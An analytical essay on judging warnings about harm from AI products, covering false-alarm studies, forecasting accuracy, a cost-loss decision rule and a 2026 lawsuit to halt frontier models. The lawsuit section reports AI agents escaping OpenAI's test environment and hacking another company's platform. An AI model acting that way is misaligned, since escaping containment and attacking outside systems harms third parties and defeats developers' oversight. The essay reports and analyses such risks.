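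The 67% bar also leaves out many probable false alarms. If experts were 60% confident that each of ten regulated chemicals was harmless, and their confidence was well calibrated, about six would be harmless, but Hansen and Tickner's rule would put all ten under "the jury is still out". The rule suits their purpose, because a lack of evidence for harm doesn't prove safety, but it would be the wrong one for estimating how often regulators act on mistaken fears.

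Mazur found that 13 of 31 alarms, or 42%, were false, a much higher share than Hansen and Tickner's 4 of 88. But he asked whether each alarm was true, while they asked whether a government had acted on it and whether later evidence had cleared the activity. For example, large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and health agencies went on recommending the vaccine, so this report counts the warning as a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner classed it as an unregulated alarm because no authority restricted the vaccine. Mazur's book was also one of their main sources of alleged cases, so the two studies can agree about the science and still report different totals.

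The four accepted cases had already appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007). Cox (2007) raised a more serious objection in a reply, *Regulatory False Positives*, arguing that the team had labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Cox thought this could explain why they had found so few false positives.

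Whether a warning is judged right can depend heavily on how the outcome is labelled, as with acid rain. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had argued that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or health. Hansen and Tickner called it a real risk, citing a 1996 federal assessment that found damage in certain highly sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir. The same assessment found that most forests were not known to be affected. For forests, at least, "real but smaller than feared" fits that evidence better than either Wildavsky's label or Hansen and Tickner's.

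### The dispute over precaution

Both sides use these counts to argue about the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. A paper from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, cites a definition with four components: taking preventive action under uncertainty, requiring those who propose an activity to show that it is safe, considering alternatives, and involving the public. The groups applied the second component when they asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys until someone had shown the toys to be safe.

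Wildavsky opposed the principle partly because he had examined well-known environmental scares and concluded that the science behind many of them was weak. He also argued that societies become safer largely by trying things, noticing what goes wrong and correcting it. A rule that forbids trials until someone guarantees there will be no error also stops people from discovering which new products would have made them safer. Waymo's robotaxis may be an example. If the company's crash figures are even roughly right, keeping its cars off the road until every doubt was settled would have left more people hurt.

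The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised the more basic objection that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because regulation can also create risks. If any serious possible harm is enough to forbid a choice, the principle forbids both allowing a product and banning it. People can act on the principle only by noticing some dangers and overlooking others, and vivid dangers are easier to notice. In 1976, American officials accepted a risk from a vaccine in order to be cautious about flu.

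Supporters can reply that a sensible version of the principle compares the alternatives. One example is the American regulation of nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat but can form cancer-causing compounds. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add a chemical that blocks those compounds. Within a year, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the compounds. The warning about cancer was worth heeding, and so was the critics' point that a complete ban could have caused food poisoning.

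Hansen and colleagues concluded that concern about false positives is not a reasonable argument against future precaution. Their evidence can't support such a general claim, because it shows only that critics of precaution had often chosen poor examples. That weakens Wildavsky's argument about past scares but not Sunstein's, which would apply even if every warning were accurate.

### Predicting a laboratory trial

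Mazur, Hansen and Tickner had to judge warnings that gave no probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, asks people for numerical forecasts. In one study, it gave the same test to biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts.

They were predicting the result of a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting standard biology tasks without human guidance (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The researchers randomly gave 77 of them leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks.

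In a laboratory trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Written tests had suggested that AI would help a great deal with such work. OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a commentary by one of the people who ran the trial (METR, 2026).

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict both success rates before the results were known. The table shows each group's median forecast, with its error in brackets in percentage points.

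| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% (+1) | 16% (+11) |
| 17 virologists | 30% (+23) | 40% (+35) |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% (+5) | 27% (+22) |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The medians of the other group, 30 biosecurity experts, fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

The virologists did worst overall, but mostly because they overestimated beginners. Their two medians are 10 points apart and the superforecasters' are 8 points apart, so the two groups expected similar gains from AI. In relative terms the virologists expected a smaller gain, an increase of a third, while the superforecasters expected a doubling. The gap between two medians is only a rough guide to the gain a typical forecaster expected. Virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for someone who has never done it, though Parry and colleagues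 didn't test that explanation.

The ranking of the groups is also uncertain. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the same order appeared in more than 75% of the samples, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant at the 5% level. Parry and colleagues warn against drawing a firm conclusion from one noisy result.

The forecasters' overestimates are harder to explain by chance in the trial. If 16% of people with AI could complete the tasks, as the superforecasters' median implied, a group of 77 would average about 12 successes and would have four or fewer less than 1% of the time.

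It is harder to tell whether AI helped at all. So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out that AI doubled the completion rate. People with AI got further through the tasks, and a higher share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. METR adds that such trials could underestimate what AI makes possible, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it. About 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to get help.

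The trial tested models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best. After learning the result, most of the forecasters who answered a second survey expected a repeat with AI to have a 7% success rate in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those predictions are specific enough to score if Active Site runs the trial again.

### A condition that came true early

In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

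The median respondent expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, according to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then ran the test and found by April 2025, within months of the survey, that o3 had already reached it.

When Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters later in 2025, the median yearly risk for a similar disaster in 2028 was still 0.3%, not the 1.5% that might have been expected. It fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial result. The two panels had different members and slightly different definitions of the disaster, which may explain part of the gap. Some of the second panel may not have known about o3's score. People may also exaggerate when a survey asks them to imagine one striking development, and then find it less alarming when it arrives.

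The outcome in 2028 will hardly help to decide which figure was better. If no such epidemic occurs, the Brier scores will be:

forecast of 0.3%: (0.003 − 0)² = 0.000009

forecast of 1.5%: (0.015 − 0)² = 0.000225

Both forecasters' scores are almost perfect, although one thought the danger five times as great as the other did. A scorer can learn much more from forecasts of the steps on the way to a disaster, such as when AI will pass a test or how much it will help a beginner. The experts expected AI to take longer than it did to do well on a written test, and they overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory.

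Experts in the study also considered a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies had safeguards against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Groups that warn about this danger should therefore state which safeguards they assume.

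### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's largest published accuracy test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions in 2022 about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened in AI.

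| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the mathematics Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both badly underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If each figure is treated as a yes-or-no forecast, the average Brier score is about 0.82 for the superforecasters and about 0.58 for the experts, both worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

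Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. They did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Those rules did well because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation.

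Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate all new technology. Domain experts expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' scepticism made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' for hydrogen but less accurate for AI.

A smaller experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt found the same weakness. Superforecasters underestimated progress on AI tests by the widest margin from 2021 to 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

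Forecasts made for 2025 were better. The combined forecast in one public survey was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The exception among the benchmarks was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, on which the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests that some forecasters ignored the existing trend, while others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that would bring scrutiny. The second group may have understood hacking well but misjudged what companies would publish.

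People's accuracy on these short-term questions barely correlated with their views on long-term risk. Someone who predicted test scores well in 2022 was about as likely as anyone else to think that AI could wipe out humanity. So a good forecasting record doesn't help much in choosing between experts who disagree about distant catastrophes.

### Forecasts of harm made in 2026

Most scored questions about AI concern what it can do rather than whom it has hurt. One exception, from the public forecasting site Metaculus, is *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), which asked whether language models would play an important part in a major cyberattack before 2025. It resolved "no", with a final forecast of 0.4%. That forecast is weak evidence of foresight, because almost anyone could have given a low figure just before the deadline. A fairer test would use the forecasts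 from September 2023, when the question opened.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* will eventually provide a better test. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its panel whether AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave a probability of 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters also gave even odds that such an event, if it happened at all, would come by 2035, and a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Combining the experts' medians gives a rough timetable:

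by 2031: 0.62 × 0.25 = about 16%

by 2035: 0.62 × 0.50 = 31%

The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, then transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

Many harms from consumer products would probably never count. Grok's sexualised images are not known to have killed anyone, and their cost is far below $100 billion. If a chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides over three years, a scorer would have to decide whether that was one event. So even if the experts proved well calibrated about large disasters, that would not show whether they can predict the harms that most product warnings describe.

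The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that the order did not meet its criterion because both models had already been released. A forecaster who had expected governments to intervene soon might find this unfair, but changing the rule afterwards would have made every other forecast on the question harder to trust.

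Professional forecasters also sometimes write bad questions. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a question that asked the same panel what share of panellists in 2030 would say that AI progress had been "rapid". The institute first reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress, which is a different quantity. If everyone is sure that 60% of the panel will choose "rapid", the answer is 60%, but the chance that "rapid" wins the most votes is 100%. The institute corrected its wording and maintained that the mistake did not affect its main findings.

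### What carries over to product warnings

Knowing a field and estimating probabilities well are different skills. The virologists knew far more about laboratory work than the superforecasters did, but the trial's main question was how many beginners would succeed. The superforecasters, generalists who started from a low base rate, came closer. The same caution misled them about AI progress, because the past was a poor guide, and people who knew the field were less surprised.

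A warning about a product usually needs both skills. Suppose the charity in the earlier example shows a dietitian the talking tutor's crash-diet plan. The dietitian can judge whether a thirteen-year-old who followed it would need treatment, but has no special insight into how many pupils will ask for a diet, or how many of those will follow it long enough to fall ill. A skilled forecaster would look for figures on how often children act on advice from other apps. If the charity's main evidence is one alarming transcript, its estimate of how many children will fall ill deserves much less trust than its description of the fault.

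Mazur's finding about sources may apply to AI, but nobody has tested it there. It could also mislead if applied mechanically. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who warned of chatbot delusions, was a university psychiatrist, but his editorial presented a hypothesis and no new research. The Center for Countering Digital Hate is a campaign group, but it had tested the image generators it warned about. A reader who considered only their affiliations would trust Østergaard more, although the Center had stronger evidence that its hazard existed. Neither gave a probability that the harm would follow.

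The tournament results also don't apply directly to warnings about AI products. Everyone in a tournament answers the same questions, while a campaign group chooses which products to warn about and may publish only when it is worried. Forecasters who get credit for accuracy also have little reason to exaggerate. The advantage of combining forecasts seems more likely to carry over, because individual errors partly cancel out whatever the subject. If five people with different backgrounds each estimate the likelihood of a specific harm before discussing it, their median will usually be more accurate than one expert's estimate.

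A proper comparison of the kinds of outsider would need a random sample of warnings, but not an enormous one if the gap were as large as Mazur's. Suppose academics' warnings were right 70% of the time and campaigners' 35%. To detect that difference, by the same formula as for the talking bear, a scorer would need:

warnings per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.70 − 0.35)² = 28

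If the true figures were 60% and 45%, the number of warnings needed would rise to about 170 in each group. Each warning would have to be specific enough to be judged right or wrong.

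## How strong a warning must be to justify delay

A company deciding whether to act on a warning needs to know how serious the harm could be and what acting would involve and achieve, as well as how often the warning's source has been right. About three-quarters of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings are false alarms, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* (2024). Taking shelter is still sensible, because half an hour in a basement is a minor inconvenience and a tornado can kill. An accurate warning can also be useless if the harm is trivial or the company can't reduce it.

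Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from UCL's Warning Research Centre, compares a warning to fire insurance, which is not a mistake just because the house never burns down. A single warning that doesn't come true isn't necessarily a mistake either, but a long record of warnings can show that a group's probabilities are poorly calibrated.

### The cost-loss rule

Forecasters use a simple rule to decide when a precaution is worth its price. It needs four quantities:

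- p, the chance that the launch will cause the harm
- L, the cost of the harm
- C, the cost of delay
- e, the share of the expected harm that a delay would prevent

Launching on schedule has an expected loss of pL. Delaying costs C for certain and leaves an expected loss of (1 − e)pL. Delay is therefore the cheaper choice when:

C + (1 − e)pL < pL

C < epL

p > C / (eL)

Suppose a three-month delay to the talking tutor would cost $10 million, the harm would cost $100 million, and extra testing would prevent half of it:

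threshold = 10 / (0.5 × 100) = 20%

The company should then delay even if there is a 75% chance that the tutor would hurt nobody.

The American judge Learned Hand proposed a similar comparison in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under his test, someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

The easiest quantity to overlook is e, the share of the harm that a delay would prevent. If a company waits three months and then releases the same tutor, e is close to zero and no probability of harm is high enough to justify the wait. A specific warning raises e because engineers know what to repair. If the charity's crash-diet transcript lets them prevent 90% of the harm, the probability needed to justify a delay falls to 11%, compared with 100% if a vague letter about "risks to children" lets them prevent only 10%.

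The answer also depends on whose losses count. Families would bear most of the harm from the tutor. If the company expects to pay for only a fifth of it, through compensation and lost sales, its threshold is 10 / (0.5 × 20) = 100%, and it will launch however strong the charity's warning is. A regulator who agreed with the company about p could still reasonably order a delay, because the regulator would count the families' losses too.

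Delay also harms outsiders. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). Whatever the merits of that case, customers lose something when a better product arrives later, and C should include that loss.

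### How much a warning should change the estimate

The p in the rule is the chance of harm after taking the warning into account. Bayes' rule gives it from the base rate and from how often the group warns before harmful and harmless launches. Suppose 5% of launches cause the harm, and the group warns before 60% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 launches:

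| | Group warned | Group did not warn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm followed | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No harm followed | 95 | 855 | 950 |

p after a warning = 30 / (30 + 95) = 24%

p after silence = 20 / (20 + 855) = about 2%

The warning raises p from 5% to 24%, which is above the 20% threshold, so the company should delay. If the group instead warned before 20% of the harmless launches, it would give 190 false alarms along with the same 30 correct warnings. Then p would be 30 / 220, or about 14%, so the company should launch.

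Most of the warnings are wrong in both cases, but heeding them saves money only in the first. Delaying all 125 launches would cost $1,250 million and prevent $1,500 million of harm, a net saving of $250 million. In the second case, delaying all 220 launches would cost $2,200 million and prevent the same amount of harm, a net loss of $700 million.

The calculation is quicker with odds. Before any warning, the odds of harm are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The more careful group is six times as likely to warn before a harmful launch as before a harmless one (60% / 10%), so its warning multiplies the odds by six, giving 6 to 19. This multiplier is called the likelihood ratio, and a warning with a ratio of 1 carries no information.

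Nobody has measured these rates for AI products, so a company would have to try a range of values. If the base rate were 2%, the careful group's warning would raise p to only 11%, and the company would launch. If the base rate were 10%, the warning would raise p to 40%, and the company would delay. Because the decision depends so much on a guess, it makes sense to look for a response that works fairly well in both cases.

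### Cheaper responses than delay

Responses differ in their cost, C, and in the share of the expected harm they prevent, e. The best response has the lowest sum of cost and remaining expected harm, C + (1 − e)pL. The figures below are again invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Response | Cost | Harm prevented | Total if p is 24% | Total if p is 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch the tutor as planned | 0 | 0% | 24.0 | 14.0 |
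| Block advice about diets | 1 | 30% | 17.8 | 10.8 |
| Release it in 20 schools first | 3 | 40% | 17.4 | 11.4 |
| Delay for three months | 10 | 50% | 22.0 | 17.0 |

When p is 24%, delay is better than launching as planned but worse than either of the cheaper responses. With these figures, delay becomes the best choice only when p is above 70%. A group that wants a delay therefore needs to explain why a limited release would not be enough.

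A limited release reveals only harms common enough to appear among a few users. If a product seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users has only about a 10% chance of producing even one case. People also have to recognise the harm, and users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o update in OpenAI's trial liked it. A limited release also doesn't work for openly published model weights, because the company cannot take them back.

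### Fifteen signatures on one letter

Fifteen groups signed the August 2025 letter about Grok's image generator. If each signature were an independent warning with a likelihood ratio of six, the odds of harm would rise from 1:19 to about 25 billion:1, which is more confidence than any letter could justify.

The signers read the same text and relied on the same test of the product, so their judgements were not independent. Suppose one group writes a letter and an ally signs 90% of such letters whether or not the launch would be harmful. The ally's signature then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 and doesn't change p. If the ally instead runs its own test first, and signs 80% of the letters about harmful launches but 40% of those about harmless ones, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. The two groups' warnings together would then raise p to 12 / (12 + 19), or 39%.

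Averaging the signers' opinions doesn't solve the problem. If all fifteen wrote down a probability and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, their average would be only as precise as the average of this many independent estimates:

15 / (1 + 14 × 0.8) = 1.2

Signatures show how widely people share a concern, which may matter to an elected official. But someone estimating the danger should count separate pieces of evidence instead of signatures. PIRG, NBC News and Alliance 4 Children each tested AI toys in 2026, and a regulator can learn more about the toys from their results than from the 155 signatures on the letter to Amazon and eBay. It would also help to know which groups read a letter and refused to sign, but letters don't list them.

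### Incentives to overstate or understate

Someone who benefits from warning of danger will give more false alarms, which lowers the likelihood ratio of their warnings. Most sources have reasons both to overstate danger and to understate it.

| Source | Reasons to overstate the danger | Reasons to understate it |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigners | Press coverage and donations | Fear of a lawsuit, or of losing officials' trust |
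| The company | To seem powerful, or to warn investors of every risk | Sales, and fear of lawsuits by users |
| Paid evaluators | Demand for more testing | Hope of another contract |
| Rivals | To slow a competitor | The same warning may apply to their own product |

These incentives can make a source's warnings much more or much less informative than its silence. Suppose a paid evaluator fears losing its client, so it warns before only 30% of harmful launches and 1% of harmless ones. A warning from it has a likelihood ratio of 30 and raises p from 5% to 61%. Its silence lowers p only to 3.6%, because it also stays silent before most harmful launches. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research, so this is a reason to take seriously Apollo's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4.

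If a rival warns before 60% of harmful launches and 50% of harmless ones, its warning raises the probability that a launch is harmful only from 5% to 6%. The rival could still be right, and if it publishes a repeatable test, others can judge the test on its merits.

Warnings from AI companies' leaders are harder to interpret. Admitting a danger invites regulation, which makes the admission more credible, but describing a product as dangerously powerful can also impress investors. Elon Musk told Fox News in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). He may have been sincere, but he founded xAI the same year, which gave him a commercial reason to want competitors to slow down.

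### Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

Needless delays could make managers less willing to listen to later warnings. Most of the evidence for this comes from disaster warnings and medical alarms. In laboratory experiments described in a 1984 book, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened people with painful shocks and then cancelled the shocks. Each false alarm reduced people's trust in the warning system.

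Studies outside the laboratory disagree. Nautilus describes a 2009 study by Simmons and Sutter that linked high regional false-alarm rates to more injuries and deaths. But a 2015 literature review found that much of the research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods suggested no such effect. In 2019, Lim, Liu and Egnoto published surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. They found that people were very bad at estimating how often tornado warnings were false, and that residents of areas with many false alarms still sought shelter at some of the highest rates.

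The findings may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Simmons and Sutter looked at casualties, while Lim and colleagues relied on what people reported about themselves, and people may exaggerate how often they take shelter. Regions with many false alarms may also have more tornadoes, so residents get more practice, or flimsier houses, so more residents die.

An online experiment by Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) avoided those regional differences. Participants received forecasts for ten seasons and could spend points on protection against extreme weather. Those whose forecasts often gave false alarms spent less on protection than those with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, even when the forecast was reassuring, because they had stopped trusting it. Spending points in a game is weak evidence of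 how people would protect their homes, but the result suggests that misses also do lasting damage to trust. If a company wrongly declares one product safe, people may not believe what it says about the next.

How people respond to a warning seems to depend partly on why earlier alarms were false. In Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington state, a faulty siren system gave eight false alarms in about four years. After each one, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming. Mackie writes that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning. Unlike a siren, a campaign group can publish an explanation of why the harm it expected did not follow.

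A company's safety team may be more like the nurses in an intensive care unit, who hear many alarms and can become less responsive to them. No one has measured how strong this effect is for warnings about AI. The cost-loss rule can include it as an extra cost, F, which the company pays only when a delay turns out to be needless:

p > (C + F) / (eL + F)

If F were $5 million, the threshold for the tutor would rise from 20% to 15 / 55, or 27%. A warning that raised p to 24% would no longer justify the delay.

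### The lawsuit to halt new models

The rule is much harder to use when the harm is enormous and has never happened. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on that day, and to ban AI-directed research into more capable AI, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*.

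The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". It also quotes a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The nonprofits argue that the companies do not fully understand their systems and have no reliable way to control them.

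They also cite harm that has already happened. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from OpenAI's test environment and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI did not find out until days later.

The nonprofits argue that this conduct breaks California's law against unfair business practices and creates a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful, including pursuing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. ABC News reports that the nonprofits also claim the threat has forced them to divert resources from other work.

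By 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. OpenAI's answer to a similar request suggests what a defence might look like. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry, not just one company. The nonprofits partly avoid that objection by suing five companies, but a California court's order against those five would not stop other developers. The Trump administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale for fear of losing ground to China.

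Hetzscholdt makes another argument that could help the defendants. He writes that the nonprofits tend to treat incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it, although people use aircraft and medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict with certainty. His criticism of their reasoning is fair, but the comparison has limits. Aircraft makers and drug companies have long records of tests, crashes and side effects, but no such record exists for systems more capable than any yet built.

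Lawsuits to prevent an AI disaster also face a legal obstacle. In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, attorneys urged caution about such suits.

### Putting the lawsuit into the rule

To apply the rule, the court would need p to be the chance of a disaster that its order could affect. Amodei's 25% can't be used as p because it covers anything that might go very badly with AI, whoever builds it, and does not separate human extinction from lesser disasters.

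The other executives' statements add less evidence than they seem to. Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI together, and Amodei later worked there, so their views are no more independent than the signatures on a campaign letter. Anthropic also told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, but that concerns the size of the harm, L, and not its likelihood.

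The July attack is better evidence, because it shows that AI agents can escape and do damage without human direction. But it doesn't show how often an escape would lead to mass deaths. The agents were running on experimental models inside OpenAI, so delaying a public launch would not have prevented the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If so, better containment might have prevented it with much less disruption than a halt to all new models.

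With no usable figure for p, it is still possible to ask how high p would have to be. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a one-year halt would cost 100,000 lives by delaying medical advances, and that the disaster would kill 8 billion people. The threshold then depends on how much of the risk the halt would remove:

if it removes 10%: 100,000 / (0.10 × 8 billion) = 1 in 8,000

if it removes 1%: 100,000 / (0.01 × 8 billion) = 1 in 800

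Someone who thought the chance of extinction was only 0.5%, a fiftieth of Amodei's figure, would favour the halt in both cases. But if stopping these five companies gave the lead to less careful developers, e would be zero or negative, and no value of p could justify the halt. The executives' warnings are evidence about p, so they do not help the nonprofits show that e is positive.

Other plaintiffs have asked for less than a complete halt. Florida wants outside oversight of OpenAI's new models, and eight states that sued the company in October want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Either order could be less burdensome than a halt while addressing some of the same danger. The states' condition could still stop such development for years, because nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a model is aligned.

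### When tiny probabilities seem to justify anything

A threshold of 1 in 8,000 is already low, and the rule would justify delay at a far smaller probability if the harm were large enough. Suppose a campaigner claims that a new spreadsheet assistant has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing human extinction, and counts 100 trillion future people among the lives lost. The expected loss is 100,000 lives, the same number assumed to be lost by halting all new models for a year. The campaigner could justify any demand by imagining a large enough future population.

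Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In the thought experiment, a mugger without a weapon promises an enormous reward in exchange for your wallet. However unlikely you think he is to pay, he can always promise enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

The same arithmetic can justify a launch. The assistant's maker could claim a one-in-a-billion chance that the product will help someone prevent extinction, and the expected benefit would be as large as the expected harm. If both probabilities are invented, subtracting the harm from the benefit doesn't help anyone decide whether to launch.

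A sensible user of the rule would therefore require evidence for the probability that is independent of the size of the harm. This could be a chain of events with some tested steps, or separate estimates from several informed people. The claim about the spreadsheet assistant has neither, while the claim about the most advanced models has at least one tested step, since OpenAI's agents did escape. The objection defeats the view that any possibility of extinction is enough to stop a product, but it doesn't apply to someone who has good reasons to put the risk at 1%, because that is not a tiny probability.

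## How labs and regulators can collect, answer and track warnings

The cost-loss rule requires a probability, and outside groups rarely give one unless asked. The groups that warned about Grok's image generator wrote only that things "would" happen, without saying how likely they were. OpenAI's wellbeing council reportedly objected to adult mode in a private briefing, which left no public wording to score. A company or regulator that wants usable warnings has to ask for probabilities and scorable wording, early enough to act on them. It then has to reply, and someone has to check later who was right.

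### Asking five people the same question

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a method for getting numerical estimates from a group of experts. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues write in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that it grew out of the Australian government's requests for help with biosecurity decisions. Researchers later tested the whole method in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency.

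Suppose the company behind the talking tutor uses the protocol in June, three months before release. It recruits five people and asks: "If the tutor goes on sale on 1 September with its current filter, how likely is it that, within a year, at least ten children will need medical treatment after following its diet advice?"

1. **Investigate.** Each person looks into the question alone and privately gives the lowest plausible probability, the highest plausible probability and a best guess, in that order. Starting with the extremes makes people consider evidence on both sides before they settle on a number. The word "plausible" discourages useless answers such as "between 0% and 100%".
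2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows everyone the answers, and they compare their reasons. They don't have to agree. They may discover that the dietitian counted a visit to a family doctor as treatment, while the forecaster counted only hospital stays.
3. **Estimate.** Everyone answers again, privately.
4. **Aggregate.** A formula combines the second set of answers.

Hemming and colleagues recommend holding back background data until the discussion, because experts can fix on a number they have just read, even an irrelevant one. The answers below are invented.

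| | First range | First best guess | Second best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's tester | 30–90% | 70% | 50% |
| Dietitian | 10–60% | 40% | 27% |
| Paediatrician | 5–30% | 15% | 15% |
| Teacher | 2–20% | 5% | 10% |
| Forecaster | 1–10% | 3% | 8% |
| Mean | | 27% | 22% |
| Median | | 15% | 15% |

With the 20% threshold from the earlier example, the company would delay if it used the mean but not if it used the median. It should therefore choose the formula before it sees any answers.

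The protocol also takes time. Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months to prepare, and another two to six weeks to question one group of experts. Outside testers often get a model only a few weeks before launch, so a company that waits until then to recruit a panel will probably get its answer too late.

### Breaking the harm into steps

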